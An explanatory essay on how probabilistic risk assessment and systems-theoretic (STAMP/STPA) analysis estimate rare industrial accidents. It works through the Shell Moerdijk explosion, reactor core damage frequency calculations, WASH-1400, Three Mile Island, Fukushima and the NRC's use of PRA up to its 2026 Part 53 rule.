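# Probabilistic risk assessment, systems-theoretic safety analysis and the limits of expected value

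## Two ways to analyse an accident that has not happened

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex technical system will have accidents and how bad they will be. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, then estimate how often each one occurs and how much damage it would do. Systems-theoretic safety analysis instead treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts ask who or what is responsible for keeping the system within safe limits, look for ways in which that control could be inadequate, and usually attach no probability to what they find. PRA has its longest history in nuclear power, and systems-theoretic methods are most common in aviation, defence and car-making.

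People need these methods because some accidents are too rare or too destructive to learn about by waiting for them. Road engineers can count the deaths at a junction, change the layout and count again. That does not work for the meltdown of a particular reactor, which will probably never happen in the reactor's lifetime, and it works even less well for a catastrophe that nobody would survive. The analyst has to reason about an event with no record. Someone else, perhaps a regulator or company board, then has to decide how far to rely on that reasoning. A common rule is to multiply the probability of the accident by the size of the loss. Whether that rule is sound for rare catastrophes is a separate question from whether the analysis was good, though people often confuse the two.

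### Risk as a list of scenarios

A definition that many risk analysts still use comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. On their account, someone who asks about a risk is asking what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. One answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the full set of triplets:

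R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Each scenario stands for a category, so "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Analysts usually build the list of scenarios with event trees, which run forward from an initial fault, and fault trees, which run back from a failure to its causes.

A long list is hard to read, so analysts turn it into a curve. They sort the scenarios from mildest to worst and, for each level of damage, add up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad. The curve gives the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people or more, a hundred or more, and so on. Kaplan and Garrick say the risk is the whole curve. They prefer "probability and consequence" to the usual formula, "probability times consequence", which they call misleading because it equates a likely small accident with an unlikely enormous one.

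### Expected loss and what it hides

Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding up the results gives the expected loss:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

This is an average, in units such as deaths or euros per year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives it as a common definition of risk.

A risk that is certain to kill exactly one person every year has an expected loss of one death a year. So does a yearly chance of one in eight billion of killing all eight billion people on Earth, because 1/8,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 1. Someone who goes by expected loss alone must be indifferent between the two risks.

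Over a century, the certain death adds up to a hundred deaths. The extinction risk will almost certainly kill nobody, but has about a one in 80 million chance of killing everybody. Their curves also differ. The curve for the certain death stops at one death, while the curve for extinction stays flat at one in eight billion up to the whole population. Some people would still accept indifference between the two because they think every death matters equally, however the deaths are grouped. But a society that loses one person a year can investigate and change something, which it cannot do after extinction, and a count of deaths leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

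The average also does not show how fragile the estimate is. A few years of records are enough to check a prediction of one certain death a year. But if the analysts underestimated the extinction risk by a factor of a thousand, and the true chance is one in eight million a year, the expected loss is a thousand deaths a year. Records would not reveal the mistake, because a century without an extinction is more than 99.99 per cent likely on either figure.

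Expected loss is still the right measure for an insurer with a hundred thousand independent car policies, because its payout will be close to the average every year. It is a much weaker guide when the loss comes once and nobody can absorb a bad outcome. One remedy is to weight large losses more heavily before averaging, using what economists call a utility function. Kaplan and Garrick show how to do this but question whether it is worth doing, because averaging discards so much information. They would rather show the decision-maker the curves for two designs, say how much more the safer one costs, and ask whether it is worth the money. The same money might buy a larger reduction in risk on the roads or in drinking water. In their view, a risk can be acceptable only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits.

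### Randomness and ignorance

A probability can express what engineers call aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, or epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about it. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats randomness as a property of the structure and ignorance as a property of the analyst. More data can reduce the ignorance but not the randomness.

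In the worked example, a structure's strength varies around a mean of 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and its load varies around a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The structure fails when the load exceeds the strength. If both follow normal distributions, the average margin is 30, the standard deviation of the margin is √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8, and the probability that the margin falls below zero is 2.673 in 1,000. This probability accounts only for random variation in strength and load. In practice, the engineer does not know the four input figures exactly. If the mean strength is really 45, the same formula gives about 10 in 1,000; if it is 55, about 0.6 in 1,000. An engineer who reports only "2.673 in 1,000" gives the effect of random variation to three decimal places but leaves out the uncertainty about the inputs.

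Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is what one would observe over many repeated trials, and a probability is a degree of belief. Kaplan (1997) later wrote in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that frequency exists in the real world and probability only in people's heads. Someone with a coin can state the probability of heads on the next toss, or can predict the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. An honest prediction of that share is a probability distribution over the possible values. Similarly, an analyst imagines running the plant for millions of years and puts a probability distribution over the unknown frequency of each accident scenario. The single risk curve becomes a family of curves, and the analyst can then say, for example, that the true frequency is 90 per cent likely to lie below a given curve.

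Whether an uncertainty comes from randomness or ignorance affects what can be done about it. Suppose that floods arriving at random give one dam a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. Suppose that a dam in the next valley has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would give it a 1 in 10 chance of failing each year, and is otherwise sound. Both dams have the same probability of failing next year and, if the same number of people live below each, the same expected loss. But inspectors could find the flaw or rule it out, while no inspection will reveal next year's floods. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) therefore classes an uncertainty as ignorance if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and otherwise as randomness, which means that two modellers can classify the same uncertainty differently.

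The hardest ignorance to reduce is about scenarios missing from the list. Critics of an early American study of reactor accidents objected that any list is finite and that the accidents to worry about are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agree that any list is finite, but answer that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted accidents too, so the objection cannot by itself settle the choice. They add a last category, "other", for whatever the analysts have missed. They estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, using the fact that no such accident has happened in all the years of operation so far.

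That is better than leaving the question out, but it is of little help with rare events. If unlisted accidents happened on average once in 1,000 plant-years, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 1,000. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence that the rate is lower, and almost no evidence on whether it is one in 100,000 or one in a million. The record is also relevant only while the plant stays the same. The "other" category needs a figure for damage as well, which nobody can supply for an accident nobody has imagined.

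### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting the unit after replacing its catalyst, the pellets that speed up the chemical reaction. Two people were injured and nobody died. Debris landed as far as 800 metres away, according to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, an article from KIVI, the Dutch engineers' society.

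In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson uses the explosion to explain STAMP, her model of how accidents happen. In STAMP, losses occur when constraints on a system's behaviour, such as a maximum reactor pressure, go unenforced. In Leveson's view, risk depends on how well the system's controls, which include managers and regulators as well as valves, can enforce these constraints. STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, is a four-step search for ways the controls could be inadequate.

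Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, which draws on the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, gives the clearest account of the physical sequence. To restart the unit, operators passed liquid ethylbenzene and nitrogen gas over the catalyst pellets and gradually warmed the ethylbenzene. The nitrogen flow was too low. In one reactor the ethylbenzene flow became unstable and twice dropped almost to nothing in the last hour, leaving patches of pellets dry. In those patches, ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the catalyst and gave off heat. There was too little liquid to carry the heat away, so hotspots formed, and the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect them. As the hotspots grew hotter, ethylbenzene also began to react with copper oxide. This reaction released gas, and the pressure rose.

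Then the liquid in a separation vessel passed its maximum level, and an automatic device closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as engineers had intended, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, which were not designed for such a rapid rise. The reactor burst, and a separation vessel burst twenty seconds later. Leveson finds that no physical control failed until the vessels gave way, so more reliable copies of the same devices would have made no difference.

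She explains the operators' actions through what she calls their process model, which is the picture a controller, human or machine, has of the system's state. The operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. They had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, and Shell had not trained them to start up the plant. Alarms and swings in pressure were normal during a restart. Their work instructions left out the nitrogen flow because operators and designers assumed it was not critical. Everyone also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

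KIVI reports that this belief went back to a 1977 test of the catalyst then in use. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the test. A Shell safety engineer, whose talk is the subject of KIVI's *Boom what happened*, explained that the company's testing for runaway reactions had left this reaction out because people considered the liquid inert. Uneventful restarts had provided real evidence about the old catalyst but very little about the new one. Leveson notes that the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents, without an explosion, at other Shell installations.

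### What a probabilistic analyst would reply

A probabilistic analyst could model much of this. *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023), a one-page summary for a database of industrial accidents, lists causes that would fit fairly easily into a fault tree. The operator did not reset the flare outlet when the liquid level returned to normal. The relief system was too small for the reaction that occurred. The catalyst supplier had not explicitly reported the new formulation, and nobody had reviewed the changes to the start-up procedure. An analyst could give each of these a probability. The claim that the devices "worked as designed" also depends partly on vocabulary, since a modeller could count an undersized relief device as a failure to relieve pressure, given a runaway reaction.

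So a PRA can include design errors and human actions, but only once someone has thought of them. To add a branch for "ethylbenzene reacts with the new catalyst", someone at Shell would first have had to doubt that the liquid was inert, and could then have ordered a laboratory test instead of estimating a probability. Marsh puts such tests first among the lessons of the accident.

STPA would not necessarily have raised the doubt. Leveson worked backwards from a known explosion, using the investigators' report, and filled in parts of Shell's organisation by assumption. Analysts who shared the general belief about ethylbenzene could have mapped every controller in the plant and still missed the reaction. Her method prompts analysts to ask what assumptions each controller relies on and how anyone would find out that they had stopped being true. That question fits Moerdijk well, but Leveson chose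 the example and developed the method herself. She acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

Defenders of PRA also concede that it has limits. The American Nuclear Society's *How should PRA adapt to a changing landscape?* calls it a powerful tool but admits important gaps, including in its treatment of human reliability, natural hazards and cybersecurity. Apostolakis, in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, argues that it complements traditional safety methods and that decisions should be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", with the risk estimate as one input among several. Analysts who give no probabilities need some other way to set priorities when they find forty weak controls and the plant can afford to fix only ten this year.

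### Three questions for every case

The analysis at Moerdijk did not find the path to disaster. Shell's engineers had tested for runaway reactions but left out the one that caused the accident, and analysing the other scenarios more carefully could not have made up for that omission.

An estimate of an accident's probability may rest on a long record of similar events, on records for the parts and a model that combines them, or on expert judgement alone. The same figure deserves very different amounts of trust in each case.

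One test of either analysis is whether people learn from it what to do. They can use a numerical risk estimate to justify building a plant, or refusing to, without learning which valves need changing. With a list of weak controls, engineers can identify those valves, but a regulator may still be unsure whether the plant should run at all.

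## Nuclear reactors: how a probability of meltdown is calculated, and how it has held up

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying and at first give off a few per cent of the heat that the reactor makes at full power. If nothing carries this heat away, the cooling water boils off and the fuel melts. A reactor PRA is therefore largely a study of how cooling can fail. Its best-known result is the core damage frequency, which is how often the fuel will overheat badly enough to threaten a serious release of radioactivity. Analysts state it per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Core damage comes shortly before a core melt, and many analysts treat the two as one event because they see little chance of restoring cooling in between.

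The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a study that stops at core damage a Level 1 PRA. Level 2 estimates how much radioactivity then escapes, and Level 3 estimates the resulting illness and contaminated land. Most American work concentrates on Level 1, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff. So the figure people usually quote for a reactor is the estimated frequency of core damage, and calculating an expected loss would also require an estimate of the resulting harm.

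### From a fault to a frequency

Analysts start with initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each will happen. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average. It has two emergency cooling trains, each a separate line of pumps, valves and pipes, and either train can cool the core alone. The event tree starts with the loss of normal cooling and branches on whether train A works, then on whether train B works. Only the path where both trains fail ends in core damage.

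To find the probability that a train fails, analysts draw a fault tree, working backwards from the failure to its possible causes. In this example, out of every 1,000 demands, the pump fails to start 5 times, a valve sticks 2 times, the power supply fails 2 times, and once a technician has left a valve shut after maintenance. Any one of these stops the train, so the analysts add them and get about 10 failures in 1,000 demands, or 1 in 100.

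A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just sufficient to cause the accident, so that repairing any one of them would prevent it. "Train A's pump and train B's valve" is a minimal cut set here. Adding the failure of train A's power supply gives a combination that also disables the plant, but not a minimal one, because restoring the power would not help. With four ways to lose each train there are sixteen minimal cut sets. The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds up the sets, which gives one chance in 10,000 that both trains fail. Including the initiating event:

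0.01 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

That is one core damage accident in a million years. As the NRC explains in a fact sheet, analysts repeat this calculation for a range of initiating events and add up the frequencies of the sequences that lead to the same outcome. The ranked list of cut sets is often more useful to engineers than the total because it shows which failures to work on.

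### When both trains fail for one reason

The multiplication is valid only if the trains fail independently. But the two pumps may come from the same factory, and the same crew may have serviced both on the same morning. If analysts know of a particular link, such as a shared power supply, they enter it as a single item in both fault trees, and it appears as a cut set of one. They cover links they cannot name individually with a general allowance. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each train's failures comes from a shared cause that disables both.

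If β is 0.1, then 0.001 of the 0.01 is shared and 0.009 is independent:

both trains fail = (0.009 × 0.009) + 0.001 = 0.001081

Multiplying by 0.01 gives about 1.1 in 100,000 a year, eleven times higher than before. The shared cause now accounts for more than 90 per cent of the result. If failures were independent, a third identical train would make the accident a hundred times rarer. But if the shared cause disables all three trains, adding the third only lowers the frequency from 1.08 to 1.00 in 100,000 a year. Making the second pump a different design would probably reduce the risk more than adding a third identical pump.

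Beta is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. If it were 0.02, the answer would be about 3 in a million, and if it were 0.2, about 20 in a million. An engineer might defend either value, so disagreement about this one input can change the answer by a factor of seven.

### Human error, data and uncertainty

Analysts account for human error by dividing a task into steps, estimating how often people get each one wrong, and adjusting for things like time pressure and confusing instruments. These estimates can affect the result as much as any equipment failure. If the operators can connect a backup pump by hand and fail one time in ten, the result falls from 1.1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in a million. If instead they misread their instruments one time in 1,000 and shut both trains down, that adds 1 in 100,000 and nearly doubles the original figure.

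The evidence about hardware is better. Siu and colleagues report that operating records for pumps, valves and similar parts generally agree with the failure rates used in earlier PRAs. The NRC also compared predictions for five kinds of complete safety system with their operating records. Four agreed reasonably well, and the fifth had too little history for a proper comparison. In early studies, experts' guesses about the frequency of initiating events were too high. PRA did fairly well in these tests, but they cover failures that happen often enough to measure, and the total probability of meltdown depends on rare combinations of those failures.

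Analysts carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result by giving each input a range of values with probabilities attached. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. Identical parts should share the same drawn value, because whatever makes the estimate wrong for one makes it wrong for the other. Suppose nobody knows whether a type of pump fails 2 or 18 times in 1,000, and each is equally likely. The average is 10 in 1,000, but the chance that two such pumps both fail is the average of 0.002² and 0.018², which is 0.000164. An analyst who draws a separate value for each pump will get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on average, which is too low.

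The calculation produces a probability distribution for the plant's core damage frequency. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the analysts are 90 per cent sure that the frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 in 100,000 because it is raised by the small chance that the frequency is much higher. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines, so the figure it uses takes some of the analysts' uncertainty into account.

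The uncertainty ranges given for a meltdown probability usually cover only uncertainty about the inputs. Analysts examine doubts about the model itself mainly by rerunning the study with different assumptions, and they generally do not quantify the risk from accidents the study left out.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the meteorite

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, began the first full PRA of commercial reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The NRC published the final report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

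American commercial reactors of the relevant types had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. This was very little evidence, because even a true rate of one meltdown in 67 reactor-years would have left a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. Rasmussen's team estimated one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, a rate about 300 times lower than the record alone could support. At that rate, with the 100 reactors planners expected to be operating by 1980, there would be one chance in 200 each year of a meltdown somewhere in the country.

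The team thought that most meltdowns would kill nobody. For 100 reactors, they estimated a 1 in 30,000 chance per year of an accident causing ten or more early deaths, and a one in a million chance of an accident causing 1,000 or more. They noted that a meteorite was as likely to kill 1,000 people in an American population centre as reactors were. The largest accident the study modelled would kill 3,300 people soon after the release, and had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. Charts in the executive summary compared these results with fires, air crashes and earthquakes, which the team found were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

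The meteorite comparison counts only deaths soon after the event, as a footnote to the charts acknowledges, so it omits the later cancers that a reactor accident would cause and a meteorite would not. Elsewhere, the summary estimates that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, so the total could be several thousand. The team also gave a modest estimate of its uncertainty, saying that its probabilities might be wrong by about a factor of five in either direction. They admitted that nobody could prove they had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

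Officials responded favorably to the study. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low, although they found parts of the consequence calculation optimistic. The press release for the final version called it soundly based and impressive.

### What the Lewis group found

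Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven specialists under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged event trees and fault trees a sound method and wanted the NRC to use them more. But they criticized the study's calculations, because the data were often inadequate and some of the statistical methods were wrong. They also found the study so obscure that outside experts could hardly check it.

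Lewis and his colleagues could not tell whether the estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much. Lewis repeated this in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, where he agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure this.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrates the difficulty. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had barely analysed common-cause failures of this kind, which suggests that they underestimated the risk. But the operators improvised and kept the core covered with other pumps, and the team had not accounted for such improvisation, which suggests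 that they overestimated it. Lewis and colleagues saw no way to weigh such errors against each other. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team claimed.

Supporters of nuclear power disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on critiques by the electricity industry's research institute and argued that the mean estimate was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. But it also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supported Lewis's main complaint.

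One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, doubting that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown. A similar view became official policy. On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Accompanying instructions required staff to mention, whenever they compared nuclear risks with others, the difficulty of placing high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience".

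The commission still supported wider use of PRA. It allowed staff to use the estimates to compare one design or accident sequence with another, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. This was a sensible compromise, because an engineer can tell which of two designs is safer if an error affects both equally, but cannot use the result to show that either is safe enough.

### Three Mile Island

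Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Kessler and Veser, in *The Severe Reactor Accidents of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima*, trace the start to a fault in the water supply to the steam generators. The steam generators could not remove the heat, so pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a safety valve opened to release steam, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve then stuck open instead of closing, and coolant escaped. A control-room light went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators thought it was shut. Another instrument led them to believe that the system held too much water. Acting on what Leveson would call a wrong process model, they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started as designed.

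Rasmussen's team had said that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human errors contributed substantially to the risk, but American regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's research nor its rules took proper account of the team's finding. The PRA was right about what to worry about, but the regulators were slow to act on it.

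The accident did much less to support the estimate of one in 20,000. Siu and colleagues count one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at American light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. If the true rate had been one in 20,000 reactor-years throughout, there would have been about a 17 per cent chance of at least one such accident, so a single meltdown could neither confirm nor refute the figure. No one had predicted this sequence of events at this plant either. The team had analysed two reactors in detail, both from manufacturers other than this plant's.

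The consequences of the Three Mile Island accident were milder than the study might have led people to expect. Rasmussen's team thought a molten core would eventually melt through the concrete floor, but the steel vessel held the fuel, and very little radioactivity escaped. The outcome is consistent with their view that most meltdowns would kill nobody, though it also shows that they could be too pessimistic about the physics.

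### Why the NRC came back to PRA

After the accident the NRC had a long list of possible improvements and no good way to rank them. The inquiry it commissioned from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin urged the agency to rely much more on quantitative risk analysis. Plant owners had begun to pay for studies of their own sites. In 1985 the NRC used such studies in deciding to let the Indian Point reactors, north of New York City, keep running.

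In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, an updated study of five plants. NUREG-1150 drew on outside experts much more widely than the earlier study and gave more attention to uncertainty. For earthquakes, it presented separate results for two competing sets of estimates, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the electricity industry's research institute. A single average would have hidden how much the results depended on which estimates were used. Outside reviewers were kinder to this study than to the earlier one. The NRC quotes a committee chaired by Herbert Kouts, who had also served in the Lewis group, as calling it "a good report" and praising its openness to criticism.

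In the same period, the NRC had the owners of every American plant look for its weaknesses. The studies showed that risk varies widely between sites, depending on factors such as the number of emergency generators and the location of equipment. An average across reactors is therefore of little use to the owner of a plant with an unusual weakness. PRA's ability to find such weaknesses is probably the best argument for it. Owners changed their plants as a result of the studies. Siu and colleagues report that estimates of core damage frequency have generally fallen since then, although they attribute some of the decline to better modelling.

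Analysts also added to the accidents they considered. After Browns Ferry, they developed detailed fire models. Around 1990 a French study found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as frequent during shutdown or low-power running as at full power. The usual analysis still left out shutdown and low-power running, fifteen years after Rasmussen's team had expressed confidence in their coverage. American analysts then studied both modes at two plants.

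The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, objects that plant risk studies consider only the fuel in the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious health hazard.

The NRC formally adopted a policy of using PRA in 1995, as one input among several. When an owner wants to change a plant, analysts usually estimate how much the change would alter the core damage frequency. An increase of less than one in a million per reactor-year counts as small. The difference between the frequencies before and after the change is more trustworthy than either frequency, because the same model produces both and many of its errors cancel out. Omitting an accident from the model doesn't affect the difference unless the change makes that accident more likely.

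### Counting the melted cores

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues compare several counts of the accidents over that period, which differ mainly in what they include. The broadest count has eleven events, including accidents at early and experimental reactors. A narrower one includes only the five reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The total falls to three if Fukushima is counted as one accident, since one tsunami caused all of it.

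| Basis | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reactor ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Reactors at the three well-known plants | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Accidents at the same plants | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Estimate in WASH-1400 | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average of recent PRAs for 61 American reactors | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |

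The observed rates are four to fifteen times higher than predicted. If the true worldwide rate had been one in 20,000 per reactor-year, 14,500 reactor-years would have produced 0.7 accidents on average, with about a 4 per cent chance of three or more. This is reasonably strong evidence that the predicted rate was too low for the world's reactors as a group.

The American record is more consistent with PRA estimates. From one accident, Siu and colleagues calculate a range of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250, which includes the PRA average. The record provides almost no information about large releases of radioactivity early in an accident. No American reactor has had one, and the corresponding range is 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000.

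Siu and colleagues call the agreement between the last two rows of the table largely a coincidence. Rasmussen's team gave no numerical estimates for core damage from earthquakes, fires inside the plant or floods. The newer studies include these, yet their total is about the same.

Defenders of PRA reply that the worldwide rates combine reactors too different to be averaged. Chernobyl's reactor had a Soviet design with no full containment building, and some of the eleven events happened at prototypes. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years, but warns that most happened in the industry's early years and many at experimental reactors. Engineers also changed later plants because of earlier accidents. Siu and colleagues say that using a worldwide average means assuming that reactors are interchangeable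 across designs and decades, which they consider plainly false.

They are right about that, and a regulator deciding about one plant in Ohio should not use a worldwide average as its risk. But every reactor that melts turns out to have been unusual in some way, and if analysts may set aside each accident for that reason, no accident can count against their estimates. Three Mile Island was an American light-water reactor, and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima used an American boiling-water design that many U.S. plants share. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the record and the predictions should prompt analysts to re-examine how they build their models.

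Researchers disagree about how much the industry has learned. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of improvement with experience. But with so few meltdowns, a statistical test could easily miss a large improvement. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues studied near misses, mainly at Western reactors, and found major improvements since Three Mile Island. Near misses are much more common than meltdowns, so they provide a better test of whether safety has improved. The study's estimate of the core-damage rate in recent years is close to what PRAs report, but it does not independently confirm those figures, because the researchers used elements of PRA to judge how close each incident came to core damage.

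The industry's safety record has improved a little with time. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* now counts over 20,000 reactor-years and still three major accidents, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years.

These differences affect which safety improvements appear to be worth their cost, which owners must estimate when they apply to extend a plant's licence. Suppose that a meltdown would cost $100 billion. At one in 20,000 a year, the expected loss is $5 million a year, so a modification that halves the risk is worth up to $2.5 million a year. At three in 10,000, roughly the rate from the American record, the same modification is worth up to $15 million a year. During the licence renewal for Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, a member of the public objected that the owner's estimate of meltdown frequency did not come from direct experience. The NRC's staff rejected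 the objection and defended the use of a site-specific estimate. Their answer was fair on method, but the owner's decisions about improvements still depended on a number that experience cannot confirm.

### What the assessments before Fukushima left out

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. Water flooded the generators and electrical equipment, many of them in basements, and the three reactors that had been running lost their cooling and melted down.

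American PRAs had for decades treated the loss of all electric power as a main route to meltdown, but analysts had given too little attention to tsunamis as a cause. Japanese plant studies concentrated on faults arising inside the plant and did not estimate how often a wave would exceed the design height, or what would fail if it did. WASH-1400 had set tsunamis aside as a negligible risk on the grounds that designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect, which protects a plant only if their expectations are right. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The company asked for further study and did not strengthen the defences in the meantime.

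People at TEPCO knew about the tsunami scenario, whereas Shell's staff at Moerdijk believed the dangerous reaction could not happen. A PRA that gave the wave even a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would have made it the largest item in the plant's estimated risk, which might have made delay harder to justify. But the company would have had to estimate that chance from very thin evidence about ancient tsunamis, and managers could have argued about the estimate instead of acting.

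The analyses also dealt with one reactor at a time. If each of three reactors independently had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in a year, the chance of all three melting down that year would be 1 in 8 trillion. No analyst would have defended that figure, but a frequency per reactor-year gives readers no other way to judge the risk of several meltdowns at one site. A tsunami can make several reactors fail from a common cause, so the beta-factor calculation used for pumps also applies to reactors.

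The reactors also affected one another. Siu and colleagues list core damage at about 4 hours into the accident for Unit 1, 42 hours for Unit 3 and 77 hours for Unit 2. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged equipment workers had laid out for Unit 2. In a PRA, analysts commonly check whether cooling will last for 24 hours, assuming help will arrive by then, but two of the three cores were damaged after that point. When one accident makes the next more likely and the same exhausted crew has to deal with all of them, the expected loss for the site is not simply the sum of three separate risks.

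In response to the complaint that no PRA predicted Fukushima, Siu and colleagues say that PRAs do not predict the future and that nobody should expect a scenario to match a real accident exactly. Their answer is reasonable for details such as which pump stopped first, but less persuasive for a wave that overwhelms every reactor on the site. Analysts have since begun to estimate the risk of whole sites. For one American site, the NRC has for the first time combined studies of two reactors, their fuel pools and the dry storage of used fuel into a single estimate.

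### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

The NRC routinely uses PRA in its inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* describes how staff assign each finding a colour, from green to red, according to how much an equipment problem or near miss raised the chance of core damage. Siu and colleagues put the chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the American fleet at about 0.5 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over a decade, if the plants do not change.

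New licensing rules give PRA a larger role. The older rules mostly use it to supplement a long list of fixed requirements written for light-water reactors. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) traces the effort to change this back to the mid-2000s. On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary alternative for commercial reactors. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, applicants who use Part 53 propose their own risk measures and targets, and PRA becomes central to deciding which equipment counts as safety equipment and how to plan for emergencies and security. The NRC expects these studies to cover outside hazards, accidents affecting several reactor modules at once, and risks from unfamiliar fuels and coolants. The first two address what went wrong at Fukushima.

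In 2016, estimates of core damage frequency for new reactor designs ranged from 4 in 100 million to 2 in a million per reactor-year. The world's reactors accumulate about 450 reactor-years annually, so at the lower figure they would take more than 50,000 years on average to produce one accident. Some of the improvement over older designs is surely real, because designers learned from earlier PRAs. But Lewis and colleagues advised against using the method for absolute probabilities without adequate data, and a reactor with a new coolant has almost no operating record.

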